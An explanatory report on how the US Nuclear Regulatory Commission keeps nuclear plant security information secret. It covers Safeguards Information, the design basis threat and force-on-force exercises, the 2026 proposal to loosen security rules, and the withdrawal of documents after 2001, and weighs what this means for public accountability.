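# Secrecy of nuclear security information and the limits of public accountability

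## Nuclear plant security and what the public might want to check

Civilian nuclear power plants in the United States have armed guards, fences, alarms and vehicle barriers, because an attacker who destroyed the right equipment could damage the reactor's fuel and release radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities, decides what kind of attack the guards must be able to defeat and stages mock attacks to test them. The NRC tells people who live near a plant that its guards can defend it, but does not disclose how many attackers it assumes, how the guards would stop them, or the details of the most recent mock attack.

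The NRC withholds this information because an attacker could use it too, which is a serious reason. But a neighbour of the plant who accepts that reason has to take someone's word for what she most wants to know, so it matters a good deal who that person is and what they stand to lose by being wrong.

### The basic terms

The company that holds an NRC licence for a facility, called the licensee, is legally responsible for protecting the site. The NRC approves the licensee's security plan and inspects the site. If it finds violations, it can issue a notice, impose a fine or, in the most serious cases, order the plant to shut down.

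Everything in the plan starts from an imagined enemy. The design basis threat is the set of attacker numbers, weapons and tactics that a facility must be able to defeat. The public version stands in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, and it is fairly vivid: well-trained people, willing to kill or be killed, who know which equipment to go for and may have help from an employee. They can carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, arrive by land or water, split into several groups, and time their assault to go with a vehicle bomb. A cyber attack is on the list as well. There are no numbers in it anywhere, neither of attackers nor of pounds of explosive. (Two fuel factories, in Virginia and Tennessee, must also defend against the theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium.)

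Attackers at a power reactor aim to disable a target set, the minimum combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause major fuel damage. If a target set consists of a pump, its backup and a power supply, attackers who wreck only the pump and the backup have not yet succeeded. The guards' job is to keep at least one element of every target set working.

A force-on-force exercise is a mock armed attack that tests a facility's guards and defence plan. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025, describes how these exercises work. Inspectors walk the site, look at where the defenders stand, and play through attacks on a mock-up of the plant. They then write scenarios that test the weak points, with help from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. In the exercise, a mock adversary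 force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the core or the spent fuel pool. One set of guards fights the mock attackers while a second set maintains the plant's actual security.

Adequate protection is the legal standard that a licensee's safety and security must meet. The NRC requires "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection against the design basis threat, which is less than a guarantee. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that produced most of the current public text, the NRC cited a 1987 federal appeals court decision and accepted that it may not consider cost when deciding what level of protection is adequate. It may consider cost when choosing among ways to carry out a particular requirement.

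The NRC judges a plant's exercise against the design basis threat. A neighbour who reads that the plant passed can therefore conclude that the guards stopped the attack the NRC had in mind, but not that they could stop a larger one.

### Who answers to whom

People use "accountability" for almost anything good that a public body might do, so the word is of little help in checking whether a body is accountable. The public administration scholar Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, proposed a narrower meaning. An actor is accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if it must explain and defend what it has done, if the forum can question it and judge its conduct, and if it may face consequences. Some scholars would drop the last condition, but Bovens keeps it because, he argues, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely handing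 out information. For a similar reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. Published documents may give a forum the information it needs, but they do not amount to accountability unless a particular forum has to read them and judge the actor's conduct.

Anyone assessing a claim that a plant is accountable for its security can ask who is accountable to whom, for what, on what evidence, and with what consequences. The answers are fairly clear for the licensee and the NRC. The licensee is accountable to the NRC for being able to defeat the design basis threat. The NRC judges this through inspections and exercises, and the most severe consequence of failure is loss of the licence.

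The NRC in turn answers to Congress. Since 2005 it has had to send Congress two reports a year on its security exercises, one classified and one unclassified, and Congress can change the law if it dislikes what it reads. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress ordered the NRC to revise the design basis threat and to consider, though not necessarily adopt, twelve listed factors, including suicide attacks, help from several employees at once, and explosives "of considerable size".

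The public has the least power to hold anyone to account for nuclear plant security. Someone who lives near a plant can read the unclassified report and comment on rules the NRC proposes, and the NRC will answer those comments in print. She cannot examine the evidence, and any consequence has to come through Congress, the courts or a licensing hearing. Accountability is still possible under Bovens's definition, because the forum need not be the general public or impose penalties itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act. Security information can therefore be kept from the public while another body holds those responsible to account. But the questioning then happens in private, and the neighbour needs some reason to trust the people involved.

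### Three questions

The question of whether a nuclear plant is secure can mean at least three things: whether the standard is high enough, whether the plant meets it, and whether the regulator is checking honestly. The public record bears on each of these differently.

The 919 comments that the NRC received before it issued the 2007 rule were mainly about whether the standard is high enough. Several commenters wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, the number who took part in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Others asked for up to two dozen. The NRC would not give its own figure, but it pointed out that two official US reports disagreed on how to count the September 11 attacks. One treated them as four separate but coordinated hijackings, and the other as a single act by four teams. The NRC also described its method. It statistically analyzed group size across hundreds of terrorist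 attacks, including the few very large ones, and considered the results alongside known attacks on protected facilities and terrorists' training manuals.

A reader can judge that method in outline but cannot see its results. The reasoning behind the rule's upper limit is public, however, and may matter more. The NRC wrote that the rule represents the largest adversary against which "private security forces can reasonably be expected to defend", given the weapons the law allows them. Because the limit is based on what the defenders can handle, a realistic threat could exceed it, in which case the NRC looks to the police and the military to share the defense. Critics suspected that the true reason for the limit was cost, which the NRC denied. The public can debate whether the limit is appropriate without access to secret information.

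The NRC's decision on defending plants against aircraft is also public. About 820 comments asked for barriers such as "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stand around a plant and break up an airliner. The NRC refused, leaving active defence against aircraft to the military and airline security, and relying on measures at the plant to limit the damage from a strike. People who think that is wrong know exactly what they are disagreeing with, but outsiders can't judge the number of gunmen in the same way because it is secret.

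The public gets much less information about whether a particular plant meets the standard. One commenter asked the NRC for a yearly report card on how each plant did in its exercises. The NRC agreed only in part. It would publish national totals and disclose in a cover letter that an exercise at a given site had produced findings, but it would keep the detailed results secret.

Much of the evidence on whether plant security is tested honestly concerns who works for whom. In the 2007 proceeding, commenters objected that the same contractor had in some cases supplied both a plant's guards and the mock terrorists who tested them. The NRC confirmed that Wackenhut, a company that guarded many US plants, managed the mock adversary force, and it conceded that "there may be a perception of a conflict of interest." It replied that the force included officers from outside Wackenhut, that no one attacked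 their own home site, and that the NRC itself designed, ran and graded the exercises. These precautions are reasonable, but they do not prove that no attacker ever went easy on a colleague, and an outsider would need the exercise records to look for that. The commenters did not need secret information to raise the objection, though, and the NRC had to answer it in public.

Suppose that a hypothetical plant, Alder Point, must be able to defeat six attackers, that this number is secret, and that its guards beat six mock attackers in an exercise. The NRC then announces that the exercise was effective. A neighbour who trusts the NRC's grading can conclude that Alder Point meets the standard, but she cannot tell whether the standard is high enough, because the NRC would have made the same announcement if the guards had met a standard of sixteen.

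In the reverse case, the NRC publishes the number of attackers, sixteen, but withholds the result of the exercise. The neighbour can compare sixteen with real attacks elsewhere and write to her senator if she thinks it is too low, but she can't tell whether the guards at Alder Point could stop sixteen people. If she learns that one company employs both the guards and the mock attackers, she can ask about that in either case.

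### Four things that can be secret

At least four things about nuclear security can be secret: that a rule exists, what the rule contains, how a given site defends itself, and how the site performed in tests. The description "nuclear security is secret" is therefore too coarse to argue about.

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) draws a distinction that is useful when the public wants to check whether a rule exists. A secret is shallow if outsiders know that someone is withholding a particular thing from them, and deep if they have no idea that there is anything to withhold. For example, an agency's photographs are a shallow secret if people know the agency has them but not what they show, and a deep secret if nobody outside suspects they exist. Pozen treats these as the ends of a scale and argues that deep secrets are much harder to justify. People who know that a secret exists can at least demand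 that it be disclosed, or ask for a reason why it isn't.

The public usually knows that nuclear security rules exist and roughly what they cover, but not the details. The NRC imposed new requirements on plants by order in February 2002, January 2003 and April 2003. In a letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the NRC (2004) listed those orders by date and described them in general terms: more patrols and guard posts, larger distances for vehicles, and better training. The specific measures were Safeguards Information, which is unclassified, but section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act restricts its disclosure.

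The dispute has been over the content of the design basis threat. The exact weapons and other details are in "adversary characteristics documents", which the NRC shows only to people who have both a clearance and a need to know, meaning a specific official or legal purpose. During the 2007 rulemaking, the drafts were shown to the Nuclear Energy Institute, which is the industry's trade group, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but not to members of the public. Several members of the public accused the NRC of secret rulemaking because it could change the details without telling anyone. Industry commenters had a similar worry and wanted the documents made part of the rule.

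The NRC answered that the documents are guidance, that everything legally binding is in the public text, and that people had managed to comment on attacker numbers and explosives without seeing the documents. That is true, but the commenters still could not tell whether the numbers they proposed were above or below the one in force. The NRC also wrote that it could revise the documents without amending the rule so long as it stayed within the rule's wording, and that same year it removed the phrases "several persons" and "small group" from the wording as too vague. The NRC can therefore raise or lower the number of attackers in the documents without changing the public text. It did accept that such changes call for a documented evaluation.

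The NRC's claim that disclosure could make a protective measure ineffective is most plausible for details of a site's defences. The position of a guard post, for example, is directly useful to an attacker but by itself of little use to a neighbour. Test results are harder to classify because they can be reported in more or less detail. A full account of a failed exercise might show someone how to carry out a real attack, while a rating of "effective" or "ineffective" reveals far less and is close to what the neighbour wanted to know.

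The NRC says its regulations have included design basis threats since 1979. It has run force-on-force inspections at power plants since 1991, and after September 11, 2001 it increased their frequency from once every eight years to once every three, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plants had until October 29, 2004 to implement their revised security plans, and the NRC scheduled the full exercise programme to resume that November. The Energy Policy Act became law on August 8, 2005. In April 2026 the commissioners approved a plan for licensees to conduct the exercises themselves, with the NRC observing, after the current three-year cycle. Safford (2026) set out the plan for the agency's staff in *Staff Requirements*.

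## Safeguards Information: protected by law but not classified

Most of the secret detail about a power reactor's defences is unclassified but protected as Safeguards Information, a category based on section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act. It includes the guards' patrol routes, the alarm wiring and the number of attackers in the design basis threat. Wilfully disclosing it without permission is a felony.

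### The test in section 147

Section 147 covers detailed security measures for nuclear materials and facilities, such as security plans, procedures and equipment. The NRC may restrict them only if it finds that disclosure would do a particular kind of harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), the rule behind most of the present system, restates the finding. It breaks down as follows:

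1. The harm "could reasonably be expected" to follow from unauthorized disclosure. The NRC need not show that it would follow, or that anyone is planning an attack.
2. The harm is a significant adverse effect on public health and safety or on the "common defense and security".
3. It comes about because disclosure makes theft, diversion (moving nuclear material to an unauthorized use) or sabotage more likely.
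4. The increase in likelihood is itself significant.

Much information does not qualify as Safeguards Information because section 147 requires a link to theft or sabotage. A report that a company underpaid its guards might embarrass the company and alarm the neighbours, but neither effect would bring the report under the section.

The test excludes the benefits of disclosure. If publishing a document would significantly help a saboteur, the NRC may withhold it however much the public would have learned from it. The main limit is that the NRC must apply only the minimum restrictions needed. In 2008 it described its requirements as "the minimum restrictions the Commission finds necessary", which leaves the Commission to decide what is necessary.

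The NRC made the finding of harm for the whole category at once. The resulting list, in § 73.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Protection of Safeguards Information*), consists mostly of types of documents. A site's security plan is therefore Safeguards Information without anyone having to judge whether a given page would help an attacker. That judgment is needed mainly under the catch-all clauses, such as the one for engineering analyses that reveal details of a site.

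### How it differs from other secrets

The NRC handles two kinds of classified information, Restricted Data (which mostly concerns nuclear weapons and the production of their materials) and National Security Information. Section 73.22 excludes both from Safeguards Information. Still, the NRC wrote in 2008 that Safeguards Information is treated more like classified material than like private or proprietary information.

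Unlike a company with a trade secret, a licensee cannot simply choose to publish its security plan, even to reassure its neighbours. Under § 73.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, every person who "produces, receives, or acquires" Safeguards Information must protect it, and a document stops being Safeguards Information only when its contents no longer meet the criteria. The text makes no exception for journalists, so on a plain reading, a newspaper that received a guard plan in the post would have the same duty as the plant.

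The term "safeguards" has a different meaning internationally, where it refers to the inspections and material accounts the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

Information that does not qualify as Safeguards Information under section 147 may still carry a weaker withholding label. One commenter on the 2008 rule wanted some licences treated as Safeguards Information because they list the types and quantities of radioactive material a company may hold. The NRC answered that these possession limits generally do not meet the definition, but that it might withhold them anyway.

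### Who may see it, and how they must keep it

The strict rules in § 73.22 apply to power reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants, spent fuel storage sites, waste repositories, and shipments of the more dangerous materials. They cover plans, inspection reports, and letters that contain protected details. Most types of protected information have no expiry date, but shipment schedules stop being Safeguards Information ten days after the last shipment in a series.

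To see Safeguards Information, a person must have a need to know, pass an FBI criminal history check, and be found "trustworthy and reliable" through a background check. Some people are exempt from the checks because of their jobs, including certain federal, state and local officials, some foreign representatives, and members of Congress who request the information for oversight. The NRC reasoned that fingerprinting them would interfere with inspection and oversight, and could delay warnings in an emergency. The exemption for Congress matters to accountability because Congress has real power over the NRC and can read what a plant's neighbours cannot. In a licensing hearing, the originator of a document usually decides first whether an opponent of the licence needs to know its contents, and the presiding officer settles disputes.

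The handling rules are old-fashioned and specific. Someone with access must stay with the documents or lock them in a container that does not indicate its contents. Every page is marked at the top and bottom, and the first page also names the official who decided that the document was Safeguards Information. A mailed document goes in two sealed envelopes, and only the inner one is labeled as Safeguards Information. Computers that hold the information must not be connected to any network that unauthorized people can use. Anyone who shreds a document must cut it into pieces no wider than a quarter of an inch and mix them thoroughly.

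Anyone who violates the rules on Safeguards Information can face civil fines, with or without an NRC licence. Wilful violators can face a criminal fine, prison or both. The rules still apply to employees after they leave the industry.

A less strict category, called Safeguards Information—Modified Handling, is for information whose disclosure would do less harm. The 2008 rule described it as covering certain quantities of radioactive and nuclear material. The current § 73.21 lists only non-power reactors, of the kind used for research, that hold nuclear material of moderate or low strategic significance. These reactors follow § 73.23 instead of § 73.22. If Safeguards Information fits neither section's list of facilities and materials, the stricter rules in § 73.22 apply.

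### From orders to a rule, 2005 to 2008

After September 11, 2001, the NRC extended Safeguards Information mainly by issuing orders. Some orders required existing holders to protect more kinds of information. Others applied to companies that had never handled it, such as makers and distributors of items containing radioactive material, which received an order in November 2003. By 2005 the published regulations no longer reflected what the NRC required. In February of that year the NRC proposed adding the new requirements to the regulations, including those for Modified Handling, which some of the orders had introduced.

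Until August 2005 the NRC could require fingerprinting for access to Safeguards Information only from licensees and applicants for power reactors. Congress then passed the Energy Policy Act, which extended the requirement to everyone who held a licence or certificate for an activity the NRC regulates, was applying for one, or had told the NRC in writing that they meant to apply. The NRC issued the exemptions for officials in June 2006, ahead of the main rule, so that it could keep sharing information with them.

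A revised proposal followed in October 2006, and it drew ten comment letters. Six came from industry and one from a private individual.

The final rule came out on October 24, 2008 and took effect the following February. Among other things, it extended the definition to uncorrected weaknesses in a security system and to some information about training. The NRC argued that disclosure could help an adversary plan ahead and make the defences less of a deterrent.

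### Sorting six documents

Suppose a neighbour of Alder Point, the hypothetical plant whose exercise results she could not interpret, asks the NRC for six documents. The clauses below, all in § 73.22, determine what she gets.

| Document | Safeguards Information? | Deciding clause |
|---|---|---|
| Published general description of the threat | No | (a), which covers "non-public" requirements; the description itself stands in § 73.1 |
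| Detailed threat | Yes | (a)(1)(xi), on the adversary characteristics document |
| Guard response plan | Yes | (a)(1)(viii), on contingency plans; also (iv), on orders to guards, and (x), on the response force |
| Alarm layout | Yes | (a)(1)(iii) |
| Report of a corrected defect | Depends on an assessment | (a)(3)(i) |
| General report of an investigation | Releasable once the licensee has fixed the problem, unless another law prevents it | (a)(3)(ii) |

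The design basis threat therefore has a public part and a secret part, and clause (xi) defines the secret part broadly. It covers the adversary characteristics document, "related information", and guidance on how to apply the threat. An NRC memo explaining what a licensee should do about a bomb of a certain size would also be secret.

The alarm clause exempts what members of the public can easily discern. The grammar leaves unclear whether the exception covers the whole layout or only the last item in the list, the duress alarms that guards use to signal that someone is coercing them.

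Corrected defects are the hardest case. Suppose inspectors find a stretch of Alder Point's fence where the alarm does not work. Until the gap is fixed, the report of it is Safeguards Information, and few people would object to that. After the repair, the decision whether to release the report depends on factors that include trends and the effect on other licensees with similar systems. If a plant three states away has the same alarm, people living near Alder Point may not hear about the gap for years. Withholding the report is a sensible precaution for the other plant, but it also hides part of Alder Point's record that is no longer much use to anyone attacking Alder Point.

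### The June 2026 proposal: looser handling

On June 23, 2026, the NRC proposed to relax both its rules for handling Safeguards Information and many of its public security requirements. It was acting on Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump told it in May 2025 to revise its regulations wholesale and reduce "unnecessary burdens" in the security rules.

The proposal, published in the Federal Register (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2026), would let people with access view Safeguards Information on networked computers. The file would stay on a protected system and the user's machine would only display it, an arrangement called a virtual desktop or thin client. The system would need the security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology specifies for sensitive unclassified information. The proposal would also let people discuss Safeguards Information over commercially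 available encrypted voice services that meet a federal encryption standard, without asking the commission to approve the product. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as turning off automatic transcription and keeping unauthorized people out of the room.

The NRC gave several reasons. It said its rules were "very restrictive" because it had historically expected people to treat this information more like classified information. It said the rules did not match the threat environment, the information's unclassified status or the design basis threat's focus on non-state attackers. It also said that cybersecurity had matured since it last changed the rules, and that stand-alone computers were a significant burden, particularly for companies designing new reactors with security built in from the start.

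The point about designers is easy to believe, since a stand-alone computer is a poor tool for a team spread over several offices. The point about non-state attackers is weaker, because a foreign intelligence service could steal a guard plan over a network and pass it to a non-state group it sponsors. How much that matters depends on how well the display-only arrangement works.

These changes concern equipment. The neighbour of Alder Point would get no better access than she has now.

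### Do public numbers become secret ones?

The same proposal would remove several figures from the public regulations. The best known is the minimum of ten armed responders at a power reactor. Each licensee would instead work out how many it needs to defeat the design basis threat. The proposal would also remove a required level of lighting, a fixed 24-month interval for security reviews and a 40-hour minimum for guards' on-the-job training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that licensees would still have to detect, assess, interdict and neutralize attackers, and that it would check their choices by reviewing new applicants' plans and inspecting existing plants.

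It does not say that the change would move information out of public view, but that is a fairly direct inference. If Alder Point's licensee sets its own minimum, the number will be in its security plans, and § 73.22(a)(1)(x) makes the size of a response force Safeguards Information. Under the proposal, the neighbour, who now knows that the rules call for at least ten armed responders, would have no figure.

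The public would lose less information than it first appears. Ten was only a minimum, and the actual number of responders at each site was already secret, so nothing now public about Alder Point would become secret. Some of the deleted detail on barriers and access control would remain in guidance, but only as something licensees may consider. Other figures would change but stay public, so anyone who thinks they are too low could still cite them. Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each member of a shift would have to take part in a force-on-force exercise once every three years instead of every year.

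The NRC could also fairly reply that a headcount is a poor measure of security. Ten guards in the wrong places may lose, and a reactor that is hard to sabotage may need fewer than ten. But with even a crude public minimum, outsiders who wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers could at least ask whether ten defenders were enough.

The same problem arises with two other parts of the proposal, which would let a licensee rely on the police or other off-site forces, either partly or, with the Commission's prior approval, wholly. Clause (a)(1)(x) also covers these forces, including their arrival times, so the neighbour of a plant that had given up its armed responders could not find out how long the police would take to get there.

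The proposal would also exempt a licensee from most of § 73.55, the physical security rule for reactors, if the licensee showed that attackers within the design basis threat could not cause a release above certain dose limits, even if guards and operators did nothing to stop them. The licensee would show this by analyzing the site's equipment. Much of the analysis would probably be Safeguards Information too, so the public might know that a plant was exempt without being able to check why.

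### The dispute over the proposal

Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, attacked the proposal on the day it appeared. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), he argued that the proposal's clear objective was to let reactor owners spend less on security. He said local police have other duties and too little training to replace a plant's own guards. He welcomed stronger protection against the theft of certain fuels and did not criticize the looser handling of Safeguards Information.

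The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is open about wanting to save money. It estimates net savings of between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of that going to industry. The estimate covers the whole package, including changes to drug testing, so it does not show how much plants would save on guards. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the agency's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the existing rules reflected past threats and technologies and that the new ones would remove unnecessary burden "without compromising security".

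Lyman's most serious charge is that security forces would no longer have to prevent an attack that released more radiation than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Plants must now prevent significant core damage and sabotage of their spent fuel. The proposal would replace these requirements with the broader aim of preventing any release above set dose values. The NRC correctly says that existing plants would meet this aim by continuing to prevent core damage. This does not answer Lyman's charge, because a plant could also meet the aim by letting attackers damage the core and keeping the release below the limit. Outsiders can follow the whole argument because both aims and the dose values are in public regulations.

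Some of the pressure for openness has come from people who broadly support the NRC's reforms. The September 2026 *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*, from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that promotes nuclear energy, praised the effort but asked for "much greater transparency", including the release of commissioners' votes and of the papers that staff send them. The group wanted to know how the NRC makes its decisions and did not ask for guard plans. An agency can disclose a lot about its decision-making without helping an attacker.

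The NRC allowed about a month for comments on the security proposal, ending on July 27. Its staff explained the changes at a virtual meeting in mid-July, according to Nuclear News' *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC described that rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations under the executive order. On November 3, the NRC published new rules for licensing hearings, according to The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. No final security rule appears to have come out by late November 2026, and until one takes effect, the law still requires at least ten responders and stand-alone computers.

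## Sensitive unclassified information and the withdrawal of documents after 2001

Guard plans and alarm layouts are a small part of the NRC's files on a reactor. Most of the files cover pumps, walls, cables and accident analyses, and outsiders need them to check whether the plant is safe. After September 11, 2001, the NRC began to withhold some of these files too, although they were neither classified nor Safeguards Information.

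### A label with no penalty of its own

Sensitive unclassified information is unclassified information that an agency withholds or restricts. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Security-Related Information* (2006) lists laws on aviation, shipping, drinking water and critical infrastructure that each exempt certain security information from public disclosure. But the Congressional Research Service has also noted that no statute defines the general term "sensitive but unclassified". Some agencies borrow a definition from computer security or disclosure laws, and what an agency withholds can depend on its own view of the risk.

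The NRC uses the label "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information", or SUNSI. Luis Reyes, who ran the agency's staff under the commissioners as executive director for operations, defined the term for the staff in *Policy Revision* (2005). It covers any information whose loss, misuse, modification or unauthorized access could foreseeably harm the public interest, someone's finances or privacy, or a federal programme. Only one of its seven groups is security-related information. The others include trade secrets, personal records and allegations of wrongdoing.

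The handling rules for sensitive unclassified nonsafeguards information (SUNSI) are much lighter than those for Safeguards Information. A reader needs an official reason to see a SUNSI document but does not need a security clearance. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control of Sensitive Unclassified Nonsafeguards Information Related to Nuclear Power Reactors* (2005), the staff suggested that licensees mail such documents in one opaque envelope instead of two, and let them store the documents openly in buildings with key cards or guards. Any change to licensees' procedures was "strictly voluntary". Unlike the rules on Safeguards Information, the SUNSI policy sets no penalty of its own.

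Reyes told the staff that a marking, or the lack of one, also does not determine what they may withhold from the public. If someone asks for a document, the staff have to look at what is in it.

### The website in October 2001

Before the attacks, the NRC automatically put much of its paperwork online, according to *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005). It published far more than the law required, and nobody consistently checked whether a document might help a terrorist.

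The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down its entire public website on October 11, 2001, according to its *Deployment of the NRC's Redesigned Public Web Site* in the Federal Register. It had already taken down some collections, including emergency plans. The NRC restored part of the site on October 17 and planned to restore the rest in stages into early 2002. Calls and e-mails to its public document room doubled, according to a presentation published by the Federal Depository Library Program.

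The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group critical of nuclear power, objected at once, and public interest groups asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suspend rulemaking and licensing until its website returned. Meserve, the NRC's chairman, refused a blanket extension of deadlines but said the commission would consider more time where a missing document had kept someone from meeting one. In internal notes, NRC staff observed that outside websites, including those of licensees and private citizens' collections of aerial photographs, held more potentially sensitive material than the NRC's site did.

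The NRC removed more than 1,000 documents in this first round, according to its *NRC Initiates Additional Security Review of Publicly Available Documents* (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2004). Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked for a list of them in November 2001. The following March the NRC promised him a list of categories, though not of individual documents, but failed to send it. Markey asked again in October 2004. That December, three years after his first request, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) apologized for an "inadvertent failure" and named the categories. They included reactor emergency plans, data tables on spent fuel pools, plant information books, and any document that gave a facility's map coordinates.

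### How the test became broader

The NRC needed a rule for deciding which withdrawn documents to restore. William Travers, who held Reyes's post at the time, sent the commissioners a set of criteria in April 2002, and they approved it in May. The agency later gave the text to Congress (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2006). Under the criteria, staff would withhold information only if its release could give an adversary a "clear and significant benefit" in an attack. Examples included drawings that locate safety equipment, the thickness of walls, and reports of which equipment was out of service. Staff had to weigh the drawbacks of withholding information against the benefits, and if the outcome was uncertain, they were to release it.

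On May 7, 2004, the commissioners told the staff to ask instead whether information "could reasonably be expected to be useful" to terrorists in planning or carrying out an attack. This is considerably broader than asking whether it would give them a clear and significant benefit, since a road map is useful for planning an attack but hardly gives that kind of benefit. The new standard is also broader than the test in section 147, because it does not mention the likelihood of theft or sabotage, even though the information it covers gets weaker protection.

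*Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure* (Reyes, 2004) turned the new standard into guidance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this paper SECY-04-0191, and its web page *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* still refers readers to it. Reyes admitted that the decisions involved "a certain amount of subjective judgment". He also warned the commissioners not to expect too much from withholding engineering files. Doing so might hinder an attacker, but how much would depend on what the attacker already knew. In some cases, he wrote, it might be better to accept that the information was public and strengthen the plant's security if necessary.

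### One engineering document

Suppose Alder Point's licensee sends the NRC an analysis showing that the building around its cooling pumps can withstand a severe storm. A staff member following Reyes's guidance would consider several factors.

She starts with the threat, which under the guidance includes every kind of malicious act, not just the design basis threat. This rarely settles anything, because someone could conceivably attack almost any part of a plant. The possible consequences do not clear the document either, since losing the pumps might contribute to a release of radiation.

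The next factor is how the information relates to the security programme. The analysis describes an engineering barrier rather than the guards who protect it, and the NRC has traditionally made information about such barriers public. She then considers what is available elsewhere. Anyone on a public road near the plant can see the outside of the building, and textbooks explain in general how a nuclear plant works. Finally, she checks whether the licensee or another agency is likely to publish the same information and whether another agency's rules apply, and finds nothing relevant.

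She releases the analysis. The guidance gives a further reason for releasing such analyses: they show that a structure will survive the assumed forces, but do not usually show realistically how it would fail. If the licensee had instead calculated what an explosive charge would do to the same walls, she would withhold the analysis. She would also withhold a drawing showing the building's doorways, stairs and pumps.

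The guidance sorts many other subjects in a similar way:

| Subject | The NRC generally releases | The NRC generally withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Site and buildings | Low-resolution layouts | Drawings that locate equipment, doors and stairs |
| Risk studies | General descriptions of safety systems | Detailed computer models, and plant-specific weaknesses that help an attacker more than the open literature does |
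| Inspections | Most findings unrelated to security | Security findings and uncorrected vulnerabilities |
| Condition of the plant | Information that is out of date | Important safety equipment now out of service |
| Electricity supply | Details of power lines needed for a licensing decision | Other data on the transmission grid |

Most of these distinctions are sensible, but they have changed over time. In 2001 and 2002, some documents were removed because they contained map coordinates. In 2004 Reyes listed map coordinates as releasable because anybody could find them elsewhere, which had also been true in 2001.

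### The document library closes

Reyes sent his paper to the commissioners on October 19, 2004. Before they had voted on it, journalists told the NRC that its online document library, called ADAMS, still contained floor plans and the locations of nuclear materials, as reported in Nextgov's *NRC restores Web docs* (2004). The documents mostly concerned research reactors and companies that hold radioactive materials, which the 2001 review had largely passed over. On October 25 the NRC closed the entire library, which held hundreds of thousands of documents, saying that it had no immediate way to remove only the suspect ones. It said that no classified or Safeguards Information had ever been allowed on the site. (That August it had also stopped publishing the results of security inspections.)

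Markey asked who had made the decision and how each commissioner had voted, because he had heard that at least one of them learned of it only afterwards. The NRC replied that the commission had decided after consulting the staff. It mentioned a staff briefing on October 22 but did not report any votes.

Critics also pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had let plants keep running during a full review of their security, and asked why it could not leave the library open while it reviewed documents. They wanted it to suspend all non-essential licensing until the public could read the files again. The NRC continued its proceedings and offered time-sensitive documents on request. It later counted 102 proposed licence amendments among the documents it made available again on November 8.

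The commissioners approved Reyes's guidance unanimously the next day. In comments included in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2004), Edward McGaffigan wrote that the NRC should not, on its own initiative, publish anything that could be useful to an adversary. Jeffrey Merrifield agreed that some information had to stay secret but asked the staff to write documents so that the NRC could disclose as much as possible.

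The NRC restored the library in stages. It returned files on the proposed waste repository in early November, hearing documents in the middle of the month, and a large number of reactor documents on December 7. At the end of December it restored files on two proposed uranium enrichment plants with the sensitive passages removed, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Restores Documents on LES, USEC and New Reactors to Public Availability* (2004). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Completes Restoration of Additional Documents to Public Access* (2005) reports that the agency restored 70,000 more documents on June 17, 2005, in addition to about 163,000 restored earlier. These figures do not show how many documents the NRC withheld. Nearly eight months after the closure, the staff were still reviewing files on companies that hold nuclear materials.

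Until 1999 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid more than 80 local libraries, mostly near reactors, to keep paper collections of its documents, and most of the libraries kept them when the funding ended. In 2006 the NRC acknowledged that some of these documents met its new criteria for withholding. It left them on the shelves because they were few and old, plants had improved their security since, and retrieving them would not be worth the cost. An NRC regional employee did remove the collection from the public library in Pottstown, Pennsylvania, near the Limerick plant. The NRC promptly returned it, saying that the removal was against its policy and would restrict access to legitimate information.

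The NRC could reasonably say that a terrorist is more likely to search a website than to visit a library in Pottstown. But this meant relying on the information being inconvenient to find, for the public as well as for terrorists.

### What someone can get by asking

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The NRC's commissioners had been negotiating with the National Academy of Sciences over a report on spent fuel. In March 2005 they set up a staff task force to review how the law applied to security information. The task force reported in May and stressed that Congress had not widened the exemptions after September 11, although agencies had become much more cautious about releasing information.

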